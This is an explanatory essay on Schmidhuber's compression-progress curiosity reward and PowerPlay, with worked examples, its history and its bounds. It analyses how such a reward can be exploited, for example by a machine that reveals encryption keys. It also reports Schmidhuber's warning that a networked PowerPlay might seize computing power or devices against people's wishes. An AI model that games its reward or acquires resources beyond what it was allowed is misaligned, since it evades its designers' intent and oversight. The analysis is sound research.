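# Agents that invent and solve ever-new problems: compression progress, PowerPlay and the question of unbounded growth

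## What does it mean for a program to invent its own problems?

Most learning programs train on problems that somebody else picked. An image classifier, for example, learns what it can from a set of labelled photographs, and then its training ends. Much of learning theory also treats the training distribution (the source of the examples) as fixed and concentrates on the choice of model, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*.

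A smaller line of research studies programs that work without such a list. They make up a problem, learn to solve it, and then make up another, which depends on what they can now do. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at IDSIA, an AI institute in Lugano, Switzerland, has worked on the idea since 1990 and has made two formal proposals for such programs.

Schmidhuber takes a child at play as his model. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (2010), he writes that even a baby who is neither hungry nor cold moves its eyes, fingers and tongue to find out what happens. Infants quickly tire both of what they already understand and of what they cannot understand at all, and keep looking for effects that are unexplained but easy to learn. In *POWERPLAY* (2011), he puts the same observation in terms of problems, writing that infants seem to invent tasks that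 bore them as soon as they know the solution.

Some ordinary learning methods also respond to what the learner can and cannot do. AdaBoost, a technique for training classifiers, builds a series of them, each of which concentrates on the examples that the earlier ones got wrong. But those examples come from a fixed set supplied by the user. The child has no such set, and each new skill makes some problems pointless and brings others within reach.

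### Tasks, solvers and repertoires

A **task** here is a problem description that includes a mechanical test of whether the problem has been solved. An example is "answer 1 to input 11 within 50 steps". In the PowerPlay paper, Schmidhuber writes simple tasks as four items: an input, the required output, a maximum number of computing steps, and a maximum size for the program that produces the output. The **solver** is the program or neural network that attempts tasks and changes over time. The **repertoire** is the list of tasks accepted so far.

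Suppose the first solver prints 0 whatever it reads, so it fails the task. Changing a few instructions could make it copy the first bit of its input and halt. Given the input 11, the new solver prints 1 and stops after, say, twelve steps, so the task can be added to the repertoire.

The change also made "answer 1 to input 10" solvable, although nobody ever tried it, so it no longer counts as a new problem. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of success on cases outside the training set generalization. "Answer 0 to input 10" does count as new, because the copying solver gets it wrong. So does "answer 1 to input 11 within 5 steps", since the current solver needs twelve. Schmidhuber deliberately allows tasks that require an old answer in less time or with a smaller program. Whether a problem is new therefore depends on both the problem and the solver, and it can change whenever the solver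 does.

Tasks can be much richer than this. Instead of a required output, the description may contain a small program that inspects a record of everything the solver did. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a robot arm has to reach a target without hitting an obstacle, and the program checks the record for both conditions.

### Why every task carries its own test

A program that invents thousands of problems has to tell success from failure without asking a person. It also has to repeat each check after the solver changes, to find out whether the solver has kept its old skills. "Write a moving poem" becomes a task in this sense only when someone supplies a program that scores poems.

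This requirement rules out more than poetry. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt or run forever. If such an algorithm existed, one could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and then does the opposite of whatever it predicts.

Without the time limit, the task in the example becomes "answer 1 to input 11, eventually". If the solver does answer, we will see it if we wait long enough. If the solver is still running after a million steps, it may answer on the next step or never, and no general method can distinguish these cases. So we can't confirm that a solver has failed just by waiting. A program that invents its own problems needs to confirm failures as well as successes, because it may call a task new only if the present solver cannot do it.

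A limit of 50 steps removes the difficulty, because we can run the solver for that long and check whether it has printed 1 and halted. This makes the question decidable, which means that some procedure always finishes with the right answer.

A limit on memory would also work in principle, since a machine with finitely many states must either halt or repeat itself. It is not much use in practice, because a computer with a million bits of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states (a number with about 300,000 digits), which is too many to work through.

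The time limit changes what counts as solving a task. If the limit is 50 steps, a solver that would have answered correctly at step 51 fails. When Schmidhuber calls a task unsolvable for the old solver, he means unsolvable within the stated limits, and a faster version of the same program might solve it.

### How short a description can get

Tasks and tests are enough to state PowerPlay. Compression progress also needs a measure of how much regularity data contains. Schmidhuber uses description length, the number of bits needed to specify the data exactly.

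The **Kolmogorov complexity** of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then halts. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, explain why the choice of programming language has only a limited effect on this length. A compiler can translate programs from one general-purpose language into another, so the two measurements differ by at most the length of the compiler, however long the string is. That difference can matter a good deal for short strings, so their exact figures mean little.

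The first string is 01 repeated 500 times. The Python program `print("01"*500)` prints it in 15 characters, or 120 bits at eight bits per character. Doubling the length of the string would hardly lengthen the program, because only the number 500 has to change.

For the second, toss a fair coin 1,000 times. A program that contains the whole string and prints it is slightly more than 1,000 bits long. A much shorter program almost certainly doesn't exist, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. By Grünwald and Vitányi's bound, the fraction of strings that a program can shorten by more than 20 bits is below 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

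The third string comes from a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short starting value, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks like coin flips. Someone who inspects the output will see no pattern, but the seed, the generator's code and the desired length describe it completely. With a 64-bit seed and 400 bits of code, that description takes fewer than 500 bits. (A generator of cryptographic quality may need so much more code that the description saves nothing on so short a string.) *The Beautiful Deception* (2025) states that, in general, the complexity is at most the length of the seed plus the length of the algorithm, plus a term that grows only with the logarithm of the output's length. The saving therefore grows with the output, because the description of a million bits is barely longer than that of a thousand.

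The obvious way to find that recipe is to try the seeds one by one, but there are about 18 billion billion of them. Finzi and colleagues prove more generally that, if strong generators exist, their output contains nearly as much unpredictable information as true coin flips, and almost no learnable structure, for an observer whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. Cryptographers believe such generators exist but have not proved it. So although the third string is simple by Kolmogorov's definition, it is random for all practical purposes.

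No program can compute the true complexity of everything an agent might see. If one could, a short program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a number far larger than the short program's own length. The short program would then be a description of that string much shorter than the string's complexity, which is a contradiction because complexity is the length of the shortest description. Trying every candidate program in turn does not help either, since some never halt and, because the halting problem is unsolvable, no general method can identify them all beforehand.

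The number can only be approached from above. The combined length of a compressed file and the program that unpacks it gives an upper limit on complexity, though in general no one can tell how far this limit is above the true value. Grünwald and Vitányi mention gzip, a common file compressor, as a practical stand-in. Real agents have to use limited compressors of this sort, often neural networks that predict the next observation. Schmidhuber concedes that the approximation will be crude for most practical predictors, but he thinks this only means that some patterns will be hard for the agent to detect and that it will learn not to spend much effort on them.

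### The two proposals

In Schmidhuber's 2008 version, *Driven by Compression Progress*, the agent stores everything it has done and observed. A compressor, a program that re-encodes this record in fewer bits and can itself improve, works on the record continually. When an improved compressor encodes the same experience in fewer bits, the bits saved are the compression progress, and the agent receives a reward proportional to them. This is an **intrinsic reward** because it comes from the agent's own learning and not from a goal that someone else has set. A separate learning algorithm selects the actions that it expects to bring more of this reward. The agent is rewarded only for regularities that it did not already know and can learn. An agent sitting in a dark room soon stops receiving reward, because its observations resemble the first of the three strings and the compressor has already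 compressed them. A screen full of white noise resembles the coin flips and brings no reward either. The pseudorandom string would also bring no reward if the compressor were too weak to recover the seed, even though the string has a short description.

PowerPlay, proposed in 2011, makes the problems explicit. A search procedure looks for pairs of a new task and a modification of the solver. It accepts the first pair for which the old solver fails the new task, while the modified solver passes it and every task already in the repertoire. The search then starts again from the modified solver. Because the search accepts the first pair that meets these conditions, it favours problems that are quick to invent, solve and check. Schmidhuber presents PowerPlay as a "greedy" but feasible way to implement the principles of the earlier theory. It is greedy in that it takes the easiest next step without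 planning for later ones. He counts this among its drawbacks, because a long run of easy tasks may delay the learning of hard ones.

### Three claims about endless growth

Descriptions of such systems tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence: that the agent never stops, that its abilities never stop growing, and that the growth is worth having.

Never stopping is the easiest of these to arrange. PowerPlay's main loop has no exit, but a program that just counts 1, 2, 3 and so on can also run forever. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Fun and Creativity*, asks for an agent that "never stops generating" novel, surprising and nontrivial data. Running forever does not guarantee this, because PowerPlay could in principle search endlessly for its next task without finding one.

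A steady supply of new tasks also doesn't settle whether abilities keep growing. A solver could be just a lookup table with unlimited storage. Each round adds one line that pairs an arbitrary input with an arbitrary answer. The old table fails the new task, the new table passes it, and the earlier lines stay the same. The repertoire grows without end, but the solver can only do what has been written into it line by line. Its ability grows if we count tasks, but not if we care about unfamiliar problems. Formal definitions of "open-ended", the usual word for a process that keeps producing something new, differ on what has to be new.

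Schmidhuber writes that if the tasks, the solver and the search are all general enough, the design leaves "few limits to what POWERPLAY may do" apart from the limits of computability. But in the same paper he expects novel tasks to become harder and harder to find, much as adults find it harder than babies to learn truly new behaviour.

A system that improved for a year at things people need and then stopped would be more valuable than the lookup table that grows forever. The hope behind both proposals is that skills acquired through play will later help with problems that matter to somebody, as a child's motor skills help in finding food. In the 2008 paper, Schmidhuber openly assumes that in realistic worlds a better explanation of the past can only help in predicting the future and in solving tasks set from outside. He is more guarded by 2011, when he writes that it will be possible to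 design outside tasks that gain nothing from the self-made ones, and that the self-made skills may even slow down the search for a solution. He asks for theory and experiments on when they help.

He also warns against releasing a general version of PowerPlay onto a computer network where it could acquire more computing power or control physical devices. Such a system would keep changing in ways that are hard to predict, and its curiosity might at times conflict with what people want.

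## How can better compression serve as a reward?

The compression-progress agent has four parts: a record of its experience, a compressor, a learning algorithm that improves the compressor, and a second learning algorithm that chooses the agent's actions.

The record holds every action, observation and reward since the agent started. Schmidhuber calls these data "holy" because everything the agent can know about the world has to come from them. He thinks it is realistic to keep them all, even for a human brain. A human life lasts about 3 billion seconds. If half of the brain's roughly 10^14 synapses (the connections between nerve cells) stored raw data at 6 bits each, they could hold about 100,000 bits for every second of life, enough for a film of reasonable resolution. This means there might be room for a complete record, but it doesn't show that brains keep one.

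The compressor is usually a predictor. Suppose the record is 1,000 bits long and a predictor guesses 990 of them correctly from the bits that came before. Anyone who has the predictor can rebuild the record from a list of the ten places where it was wrong. Each place takes about 10 bits to write down, so the compressed record is about 100 bits plus the length of the predictor. Predictors that output probabilities can also be used to compress, by giving short codes to likely events and long codes to unlikely ones.

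Schmidhuber leaves open which learning algorithm improves the compressor; it could, for example, train a neural network on the stored record. The part that chooses actions is a reinforcement learner, an algorithm that tries actions and comes to favour those that bring more reward. It is meant to maximize the expected sum of all rewards until the end of the agent's life. The agent can add external rewards, such as a penalty for bumping into a wall, to the intrinsic reward, but most of the theory concerns the case where the external reward is always zero.

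### The formula

In both the 2008 and the 2010 papers, Schmidhuber defines the intrinsic reward at time t+1, in its simplest form, as

r(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1))

Here h(≤t+1) is the whole record up to time t+1, p(t) is the old compressor and p(t+1) is the new one. C is the number of bits a compressor needs for the record, including the bits that describe the compressor itself. The papers allow other ways of comparing the two bit counts, but taking their difference is the most obvious.

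The formula works only if both terms use the same record. Suppose the old compressor encoded yesterday's record in 500 bits and would need another 200 for today's observations. The agent then learns something, and the new compressor encodes everything in 650 bits. On the same record, the length falls from 700 bits to 650, so the agent receives a reward of 50. If we compared yesterday's total with today's, we would see a rise from 500 to 650 and wrongly conclude that the agent had got worse.

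The order of the terms also matters. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2007) reverses them but keeps the same subtraction, so every improvement would earn a negative reward. The 2008 version has the correct sign.

### A worked example

Suppose a lamp flashes a 10-bit pattern 100 times in front of the agent. At first the compressor stores what arrives unchanged, so the record takes up 1,000 bits. Then the learning algorithm finds the repetition. The new compressor needs 10 bits for the pattern, 7 for the number 100 and, say, 43 for the instruction to repeat, or 60 in all. The agent's reward is the number of bits saved, 1,000 − 60 = 940.

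At the next step the old and new compressors are the same, so the reward is zero. It stays at zero if the lamp keeps flashing, because both compressors already encode the extra copies as a larger count. The size of the reward also depends on how much data the discovery covers. If the learning algorithm had found the repetition after only 20 copies, the record would have taken up 200 bits, and the agent would have received a reward of about 140, with nothing added for the later 80 copies.

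If the lamp shows 1,000 coin flips instead, the record takes about 1,000 bits, and almost certainly no compressor can shorten it noticeably. The agent therefore never earns a reward. A compressor could memorize the flips, but C includes the compressor's own length, so this would move the bits from the encoded record into the compressor without reducing the total.

Schmidhuber also gives a version of C that charges for running time:

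C_time(p, h) = C(p, h) + log₂ τ(p, h)

where τ is the number of steps the compressor takes to reproduce the record. Under this measure, saving one bit is worth as much as halving the running time. In the lamp example, suppose the old program takes 1,000 steps and the new one 4,000. The logarithms are about 10 and 12, so the cost falls from 1,010 to 72 and the reward is 938 instead of 940. The charge makes little difference here, but it would wipe out a saving of ten bits if the new program ran 2,000 times as long as the old one. It also means that the agent can earn a reward for a faster program of the same length.

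The penalty for running time doesn't include the time the learning algorithm spent looking for the new compressor. For data like the pseudorandom string described earlier, which has a description of fewer than 500 bits, most of the computation goes into finding the seed. The generator runs quickly once the seed is known, so an agent that somehow found it would earn a reward of more than 500 bits even after the penalty.

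If the agent were rewarded for how few bits its record takes to encode, rather than for improvement in compression, it would do well in a dark room, where the record always takes few bits. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues proposed in 2010 that agents act to make their own predictions come true, and they anticipated the objection that such agents ought to seek out a dark room and stay there. Schmidhuber thinks this objection counts against their theory but not against his, because his agents earn no reward there once the darkness is predictable.

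### Acting to learn more

An agent can earn the reward by finding a better encoding of what it has already seen, or by collecting new data that it can learn to compress. The second way requires it to predict where it will learn something. Schmidhuber gives the example of a world full of red and blue boxes. Each red box contains a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and each blue box contains a generator of white noise. The agent has never seen the contents of the next red box, but it can learn from earlier boxes to expect progress from red ones, and so learn the simple rule of opening them.

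In the detailed algorithm, two loops run side by side. In one, the controller (the part that chooses actions) takes an action, observes the result, checks whether any reward has arrived and adjusts itself. The other loop copies the record, tests the old compressor on that copy, trains a new compressor, tests it on the same copy and sends the difference in performance to the controller as a reward.

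The compressor loop can be very slow because a full measurement takes time proportional to the length of the record, which never stops growing. By the time the reward for a discovery arrives, the controller may have taken thousands of further actions, and it has to work out which actions earned the reward. Schmidhuber concedes that this may be hard for the reinforcement learner. He suggests that some of the measuring and training could happen during "sleep", and reports that the systems built up to 2010 used only parts of the record to save time.

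Schmidhuber also uses the formula to interpret human culture. Newton's law of gravity is a short rule that shortens the description of every falling apple, and he calls any unusually large saving of this kind a discovery. In his account, a good song is one that we haven't heard too often recently and in which we can find a pattern. He says a joke works because the listener fails to predict the punch line but quickly learns to connect it with what came before. These interpretations rest mostly on examples that he chose, and nobody has measured the bits saved in a listener's head. He proposes a test in which people would learn to predict sequences of events and report how rewarding they found it. If the theory is right, they will find it most rewarding when their predictions are improving fastest.

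### How the reward changed between 1990 and 2006

The formula came after about 15 years of attempts to build curious agents. The earliest reward, which Schmidhuber (1991) described in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, was the size of the prediction error. One neural network learned to predict what the agent would observe next, and another chose actions and received more reward the worse those predictions were. This reward was meant to lead the agent to unfamiliar places, where its predictor would improve. As the errors shrank, the reward would fall and the agent would move on.

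Rewarding prediction error doesn't work if the errors never shrink. A predictor facing a fair coin can do no better than a forecast of one half, which is wrong by one half every time, so the agent could collect the reward indefinitely. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, identified this fault and a related one. An agent that pursues large errors may get stuck on parts of the world that are predictable in principle but hard to learn, even when easier things to learn are available elsewhere.

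He therefore rewarded improvement instead of error. In one version, an extra network learned to estimate the predictor's error in each situation, and the agent received a reward when this expected error fell. For the coin, the expected error soon settles at one half, so the reward stops. In another version, the extra network learned to predict how training would change the predictor's output. For the coin, the output moves up after heads and down after tails, and these changes cancel over many flips.

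Schmidhuber reports an experiment with a curious agent in a two-dimensional world of 100 states, where some of the world's reactions were random and others were fixed. The predictor's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster with this agent than with random search, because the agent had learned to spend its time where its predictor could still improve. The result supports the idea, but it comes from one very small world. The experiment also didn't compare the agent with one using the 1990 reward, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from rewarding improvements instead of errors.

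Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, a robotics researcher, and colleagues later objected that comparing the learner just before and just after a single experience could be sensitive to chance. Schmidhuber replied that the 1991 system was designed to handle this problem, since random changes cancel each other. Any single reading can still mislead, so this defence depends on averaging. The 1991 paper recommends a small learning rate for the extra network, which makes it average over many experiences.

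The next change, by Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1995, concerned how to measure improvement in a world governed by chance. Squared error is a rough measure there, because even a perfect predictor keeps making errors. They rewarded information gain, which measures how far an observation changes the predictor's probabilities. If p is the old probability of each outcome and q is the new one, a standard way to write this quantity is

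D = Σ q log₂(q/p)

Suppose the agent first gives a door a 50 percent chance of opening when pushed, then raises this to 90 percent after some trials. Then D = 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. If the new probabilities are right, this is also the average number of bits per push that the agent will save by encoding the results with them instead of the old ones. So by 1995 the reward was already close to a measure of compression.

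But a predictor of this kind can find only statistical patterns. Schmidhuber gives the example of the digits of π. A short program computes all of them, yet a learner that predicts each digit from the previous few will do no better than guessing. (He states as fact that every finite sequence of digits occurs in π as often as it would in random data, which mathematicians believe but have not proved.) The implementation also considered only single events, not whole sequences.

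### The betting game

Between 1997 and 2002, Schmidhuber addressed this limitation by letting the agent invent experiments in the form of programs. He used two modules, which he called the left brain and the right brain. Both could write programs in a general-purpose language, with loops and subroutines, and modify their own code.

A round of the game starts when one module proposes a program to run and bets on its outcome. The other module can decline the bet or accept it by predicting a different outcome. If it accepts, the system runs the program and checks the result. The stake, which serves as the intrinsic reward, then moves from the loser to the winner, so the game is zero-sum.

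Suppose the left brain has learned that a certain program always leaves an even number in memory. It can propose that program and bet on "even". If the right brain has not yet learned this and bets on "odd", it loses. After a few losses it will learn to decline the bet, and the left brain has to find something else the right brain would get wrong. A program that tosses a fair coin gives neither module an advantage in the long run. What counts as new therefore depends on what the opponent currently knows, and changes as the opponent learns.

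The design was also meant to account for computation time, which the earlier rewards did not include. Both modules try to maximize their reward per unit of time, so a long experiment is worth proposing only if the expected winnings justify its length. The modules can also decide when to run their own learning procedures, so they can learn whether learning is worth the time it takes.

Schmidhuber reports that the system built more complex skills out of simpler ones and went through several distinct stages of behaviour, both with and without external reward. He still considers many parts of it promising for practical agents. But he thinks later versions should use a more powerful reinforcement learner, and acknowledges that the system was not guaranteed to behave optimally.

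### From prediction to compression

In *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts*, Schmidhuber (2006) gave the reward its present form. He proposed measuring the predictor on the entire record and listed several ways to do so, including the length of a program that reproduces the record. He admitted that, as far as he knew, no experiment had yet used such measures. All earlier systems had relied on simplifying assumptions.

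Measuring compression over the whole record guards against a fault that the earlier systems shared. If the reward depends only on recent observations, the predictor can forget old lessons while learning new ones without any effect on the reward. When the whole record is measured, forgetting worsens the measured compression.

Counting bits instead of errors avoids rewarding the agent for memorization. Suppose the agent has recorded 1,000 coin flips, coded as 0 and 1, and its predictor always answers one half. The squared error is 0.25 per flip, or 250 in total. If the predictor then memorizes the flips, the error on the record drops to zero, and a reward based on squared error would count that drop as progress. The compression measure also includes the size of the predictor, which grows by about 1,000 bits and cancels the bits saved on encoding the flips.

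In these respects the 2006 reward is better defined than its predecessors. But it is much harder to compute, and the experimental results Schmidhuber cites come from the simpler versions. He reports that intrinsic rewards in the systems from 1991 to 2002 could help agents collect external reward substantially faster. But he notes that one can always design a world in which the preference for regularities makes the agent do worse.

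### The optimal agent

In the 2007 paper, Schmidhuber describes what the best possible controller would do with this reward in an agent with no external reward. If we set aside computing time, it would concentrate on things that it can't yet compress but soon will. It would avoid whatever it can already compress, whatever seems likely to stay incompressible, and whatever would take more effort to learn than something else of equal value.

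An agent rewarded for compression progress has to plan. It might spend a week building an instrument, making no such progress in the meantime, because the instrument would later allow a large discovery. PowerPlay, a greedy simplification of the theory, gives up this kind of planning. The agent also has to predict that its reward from any one source will decline as it learns. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms are not guaranteed to behave optimally when rewards change in this way.

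A theoretical solution exists as long as the reward is computable. Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, so the agent must measure compression with a limited compressor, and its behaviour is optimal only relative to that compressor's limits.

The solution builds on a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s. We don't know which laws govern the agent's world, so we give a positive weight to every probability distribution in a very broad class, which includes all those that a program can compute, and predict with the weighted sum. Each new observation shifts the weight towards the distributions that predicted it well. AIXI, an agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined, uses this weighted sum to choose actions. It considers every course of action up to some horizon, calculates the expected reward of each, takes the first step of the best one, observes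 the result and starts again.

Hutter proved that the average reward of such an agent approaches that of an agent that knew the laws of its world from the beginning, if some single policy can achieve this in every world under consideration. The condition fails, for example, for two worlds that look the same at the start, each with a left and a right door. In one world the left door locks behind the agent forever and leaves it with nothing to learn, and in the other the right door does, so no policy can do well in both.

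Nobody can run AIXI, because its mixture contains infinitely many distributions and is not computable. Hutter also defined a computable variant that considers only programs up to a chosen length and running time. But the number of programs doubles with every extra bit of length, so even this variant may be slower by an enormous constant factor.

Schmidhuber's alternative is the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites. It starts with an ordinary problem solver and a procedure that searches for mathematical proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its software and the sum of rewards it should maximize. It makes a change only when it finds a proof that, by that standard, making the change now is better than continuing to search for another one. So its axioms justify every change it makes, but it can't use an improvement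 whose value it can't prove, and there is no guarantee that it will find useful proofs soon.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that the theory leaves open how a real agent should best use the limited number of instructions it can execute per second, say 10 trillion. Until someone answers that question, he writes, practical systems have to rely on approximations and rules of thumb.

An optimal agent that cared only about external reward would explore whenever exploring helped, so it is unclear why an agent would need a separate curiosity reward. Schmidhuber agrees that such an agent would explore, but defends the built-in reward as a shortcut. If curiosity is useful in most realistic worlds, building it in saves the agent the possibly huge amount of computation it would need to discover this for itself. The strength of this argument depends on how often curiosity is useful in realistic worlds.

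### When would the agent stop?

In the 2010 talk that asks for an agent that never stops producing novel data, Schmidhuber says it needs two learning modules: a model of its growing record and a general reinforcement learner. It does not follow that every agent with both modules will continue forever, and the longer 2010 paper does not prove that one will.

Schmidhuber writes in that paper that the intrinsic reward vanishes in environments where there is eventually nothing new to learn. In the world of boxes, the reward runs out after the agent has learned the pattern in the last red box. He adds that if external rewards such as daily food continue, the intrinsic reward eventually becomes negligible.

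The world must therefore keep supplying regularities that the agent does not yet know. They must also be regularities that this particular agent can learn, since a pattern beyond the reach of its compressor earns it no more than noise does. And the controller must be able to find them, which only the optimal versions come with any guarantee of doing. Even those versions maximize reward only up to a final time T, when the agent's life ends. (Whether the total reward has a ceiling even in a world that meets all these conditions is a further question.)

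On his website, Schmidhuber makes the claim without the conditions. He writes in *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)* that the curious agents he has built since 1990 "never stop generating novel & surprising stuff". Yet in the 2010 paper he writes that his systems had so far gained only a few hours of very simple experience in limited artificial worlds.

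## Can the compression reward be fooled, and can it be paid forever?

An agent rewarded for compression progress gets no reward from watching a fair coin being flipped, whereas an agent with the 1990 reward for prediction error would keep getting it. Researchers call this fault of the older reward the noisy-TV problem, after an agent that spends its whole life watching TV static. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) describes three rewards that avoid it: compression progress, information gain and learning progress (improvement on some task). Under all three, an object stops being interesting once the learner can learn nothing more from it.

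This protects the reward, but the agent must still spend time on noise before giving up, because no general method can distinguish noise from data whose pattern nobody has found yet. The agent can judge when to stop only by its past failures, so it may give up too early or too late.

### When the key arrives after the data

Data that looks like noise but has a short description causes more trouble. In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Moshe Looks (2010) describes a thought experiment he credits to Steve Rayhawk. A pseudorandom generator stretches a seed of n bits into a sequence of 2ⁿ bits. An agent with limited computing power finds no pattern in the sequence and stores all of it. The agent then looks up the seed and replaces the sequence with the seed and the generator's code. With n = 20, a record of about a million bits shrinks to 20 bits plus a fixed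 amount of code, and the reward grows without limit as n increases. Looks remarks that most people would find this kind of progress very uninteresting.

In online discussions of the theory, other critics have described the same trick with encryption. A machine encrypts a long run of zeros under a secret key, shows the agent the result and then reveals the key. If each round has a million bits of output and a 128-bit key, the agent earns a reward of almost a million bits per round. A new key earns it the same reward again, so an agent with such a machine would have little reason to study anything else.

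The trick works only if the key arrives after the data. An agent that already has the key can predict every bit as it comes in, which leaves no bits to save. The record also contains the agent's own actions, so if the agent had typed in the key itself, a good compressor might find it there. A machine that picks the key out of the agent's sight avoids this problem.

The key doesn't exactly fool the agent, since the new description is shorter and reproduces every bit, and the key is a true fact about how the data came about. But the reward depends only on how many bits are saved, not on what they describe. If a lifetime of falling apples takes up less than a million bits of the record, the agent earns more reward from one round with the machine than from discovering the law of gravity.

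Looks shows that the objection depends on how the agent accounts for computing time. If the agent ignores computing time, a short program can try every seed in turn, compare the output with the beginning of the sequence, and print the rest when it finds a match. This description consists of the program and roughly the first n bits of the sequence, so replacing those bits with the n-bit seed does not make it shorter.

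If the agent also counts the logarithm of the running time, knowing the seed saves a little. The search takes about n × 2ⁿ steps and printing from the seed takes about 2ⁿ, so the logarithms differ by log₂ n, or about 4 bits for n = 20. The difference is larger when the output is short compared with the number of possible keys. For the 128-bit key and the million bits of output, searching takes about 2¹³⁵ steps and decoding about 2²⁰, so knowing the key saves about 115 bits, still far fewer than a million.

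But both calculations assume that the agent's old compressor already contained the search program. A real agent could never run the 2¹³⁵ steps needed to check that such a program works, so it stores the bits uncompressed and is rewarded for nearly the full million when the key arrives. Looks points out that the compression-progress principle is meant for these limited agents.

Schmidhuber suggests weighting compression progress by the importance of the data. Pseudorandom sequences would get a weight of zero, while books and human faces would get positive weights. He calls this less elegant but perhaps more practical. However, somebody has to choose the weights, so the reward no longer comes only from the agent's own learning.

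Looks thanks Schmidhuber for discussing the subject but reports no reply from him. Schmidhuber comes closest to an answer in the 2008 paper, where he remarks that the agent loses interest in data that would take more effort to make compressible than other data. This would stop the agent from searching for keys by brute force, but it would not keep the agent away from a machine that reveals them, because there the saving takes little effort.

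### Where the reward comes from

Some simple bookkeeping shows why the encryption machine can keep paying, and what any other endless source of reward must look like. Let L(t) be the length in bits of the compressed record at time t, including the compressor. When a new observation arrives, the current compressor needs some extra bits to encode it. Call this arrival cost a(t+1):

a(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t), h(≤t))

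The first term in the reward formula is the cost of the enlarged record under the old compressor, which is L(t) + a(t+1). The second is L(t+1). So

r(t+1) = L(t) + a(t+1) − L(t+1)

When we add up the rewards from the first step to step T, every intermediate L appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and these cancel:

r(1) + … + r(T) = L(0) + [a(1) + … + a(T)] − L(T)

The total reward therefore equals the initial code length, plus the bits needed to encode each observation when it arrived, minus the final code length. In the lamp example, the initial length is zero, the flashes take 1,000 bits to encode as they arrive, and the final description takes 60, so the total is 940 bits. Since the derivation is only algebra, it holds for any compressor and for the version of C that includes running time.

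Code lengths can't be negative, so the agent's total reward can't exceed its initial code length plus the bits needed to encode new data as it arrives. For the reward to grow without limit, the total bits needed on arrival must exceed the final code length by an amount that grows without limit. Coin flips don't meet this condition because each takes one bit to encode when it arrives and still takes one bit at the end. Darkness takes almost no bits from the beginning. Endless reward requires an endless supply of data that takes many bits to encode at first but can be compressed later.

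A series of scientific discoveries would supply such data, and so does the encryption machine. The identity also shows why it is hard to get more reward from another source than from the machine. If the agent's sensors deliver at most b bits per step, and the compressor never uses more than b bits to store them, the agent's long-run average reward cannot exceed b bits per step. A machine that fills the sensors with encrypted zeros and then reveals the keys comes close to this maximum. Ordinary experience yields less reward because part of it is already predictable when it arrives and part is noise that can never be compressed.

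### Why an ideal learner earns so little

Suppose a learner had unlimited computing time and predicted data with Solomonoff's weighted sum over everything a program could compute. This sum gives a program of k bits a weight of about 2⁻ᵏ, so the learner needs at most about k bits in total to encode any data that the program prints, however long the printout is. If k is the length of the shortest such program, the final description can't be shorter than k bits. The total number of bits used to encode the data as it arrives can therefore exceed the length of the final description by at most a constant, which depends on the programming language and not on the amount of data.

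This learner would not earn 940 bits from the lamp. After a few copies of the pattern, it would suspect a repetition and need almost no bits to encode the remaining flashes as they arrived. It would also work out each of the encryption machine's keys early in the round. The agent's limited computing power makes it vulnerable to late keys, but also allows compression progress to continue for long, because a learner that sees every pattern at once has nothing left to discover in old data.

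### How much information can a Bayesian learner gain?

Some researchers reward an agent for finding out which world it is in. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the information gain from an observation as the entropy of the agent's beliefs before the observation minus their entropy afterwards. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If the agent considers eight worlds equally likely, its uncertainty is 3 bits. An observation that rules out four of them leaves 2 bits, so the information gain is 1 bit.

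When we add up these gains, the intermediate uncertainties also cancel. Whatever the agent does, its total gain is the uncertainty it started with minus the uncertainty that remains, so here it can't exceed 3 bits. If gain is instead defined as the divergence between the agent's old and new beliefs, one very surprising observation can bring a gain larger than the initial entropy, but the expected total still can't exceed it. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) describes the expected gain as mutual information, which is the number of bits that future inputs are expected to provide about what the agent is trying to learn. This number can't exceed the agent's initial uncertainty.

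The expected total is therefore finite whenever the initial entropy is finite, as it always is for a finite list of fixed worlds. In other cases it can be infinite. Suppose the agent is trying to learn the probability that a coin lands heads, which could be any number between 0 and 1. In the long run, its expected total gain rises by about one bit each time the number of flips quadruples. This growth has no limit, but the reward per flip shrinks towards zero. The entropy is also infinite if the agent gives every computable world a weight of 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the length of its shortest program. If part of the world keeps changing, an agent that tries to track it can keep gaining information about it.

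Agents built to maximize such gains are called knowledge-seeking agents. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* attributes the information-seeking kind to a 2013 paper by Orseau and colleagues and compares it with an older kind that seeks entropy in its observations. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that the entropy-seeking agent watches noise instead of trying to find out which world it is in. In deterministic worlds that a program can compute, both kinds eventually come close to the best possible behaviour by their own standards. Both works define the agents only up to a finite time, so neither claims that an agent can collect an infinite total.

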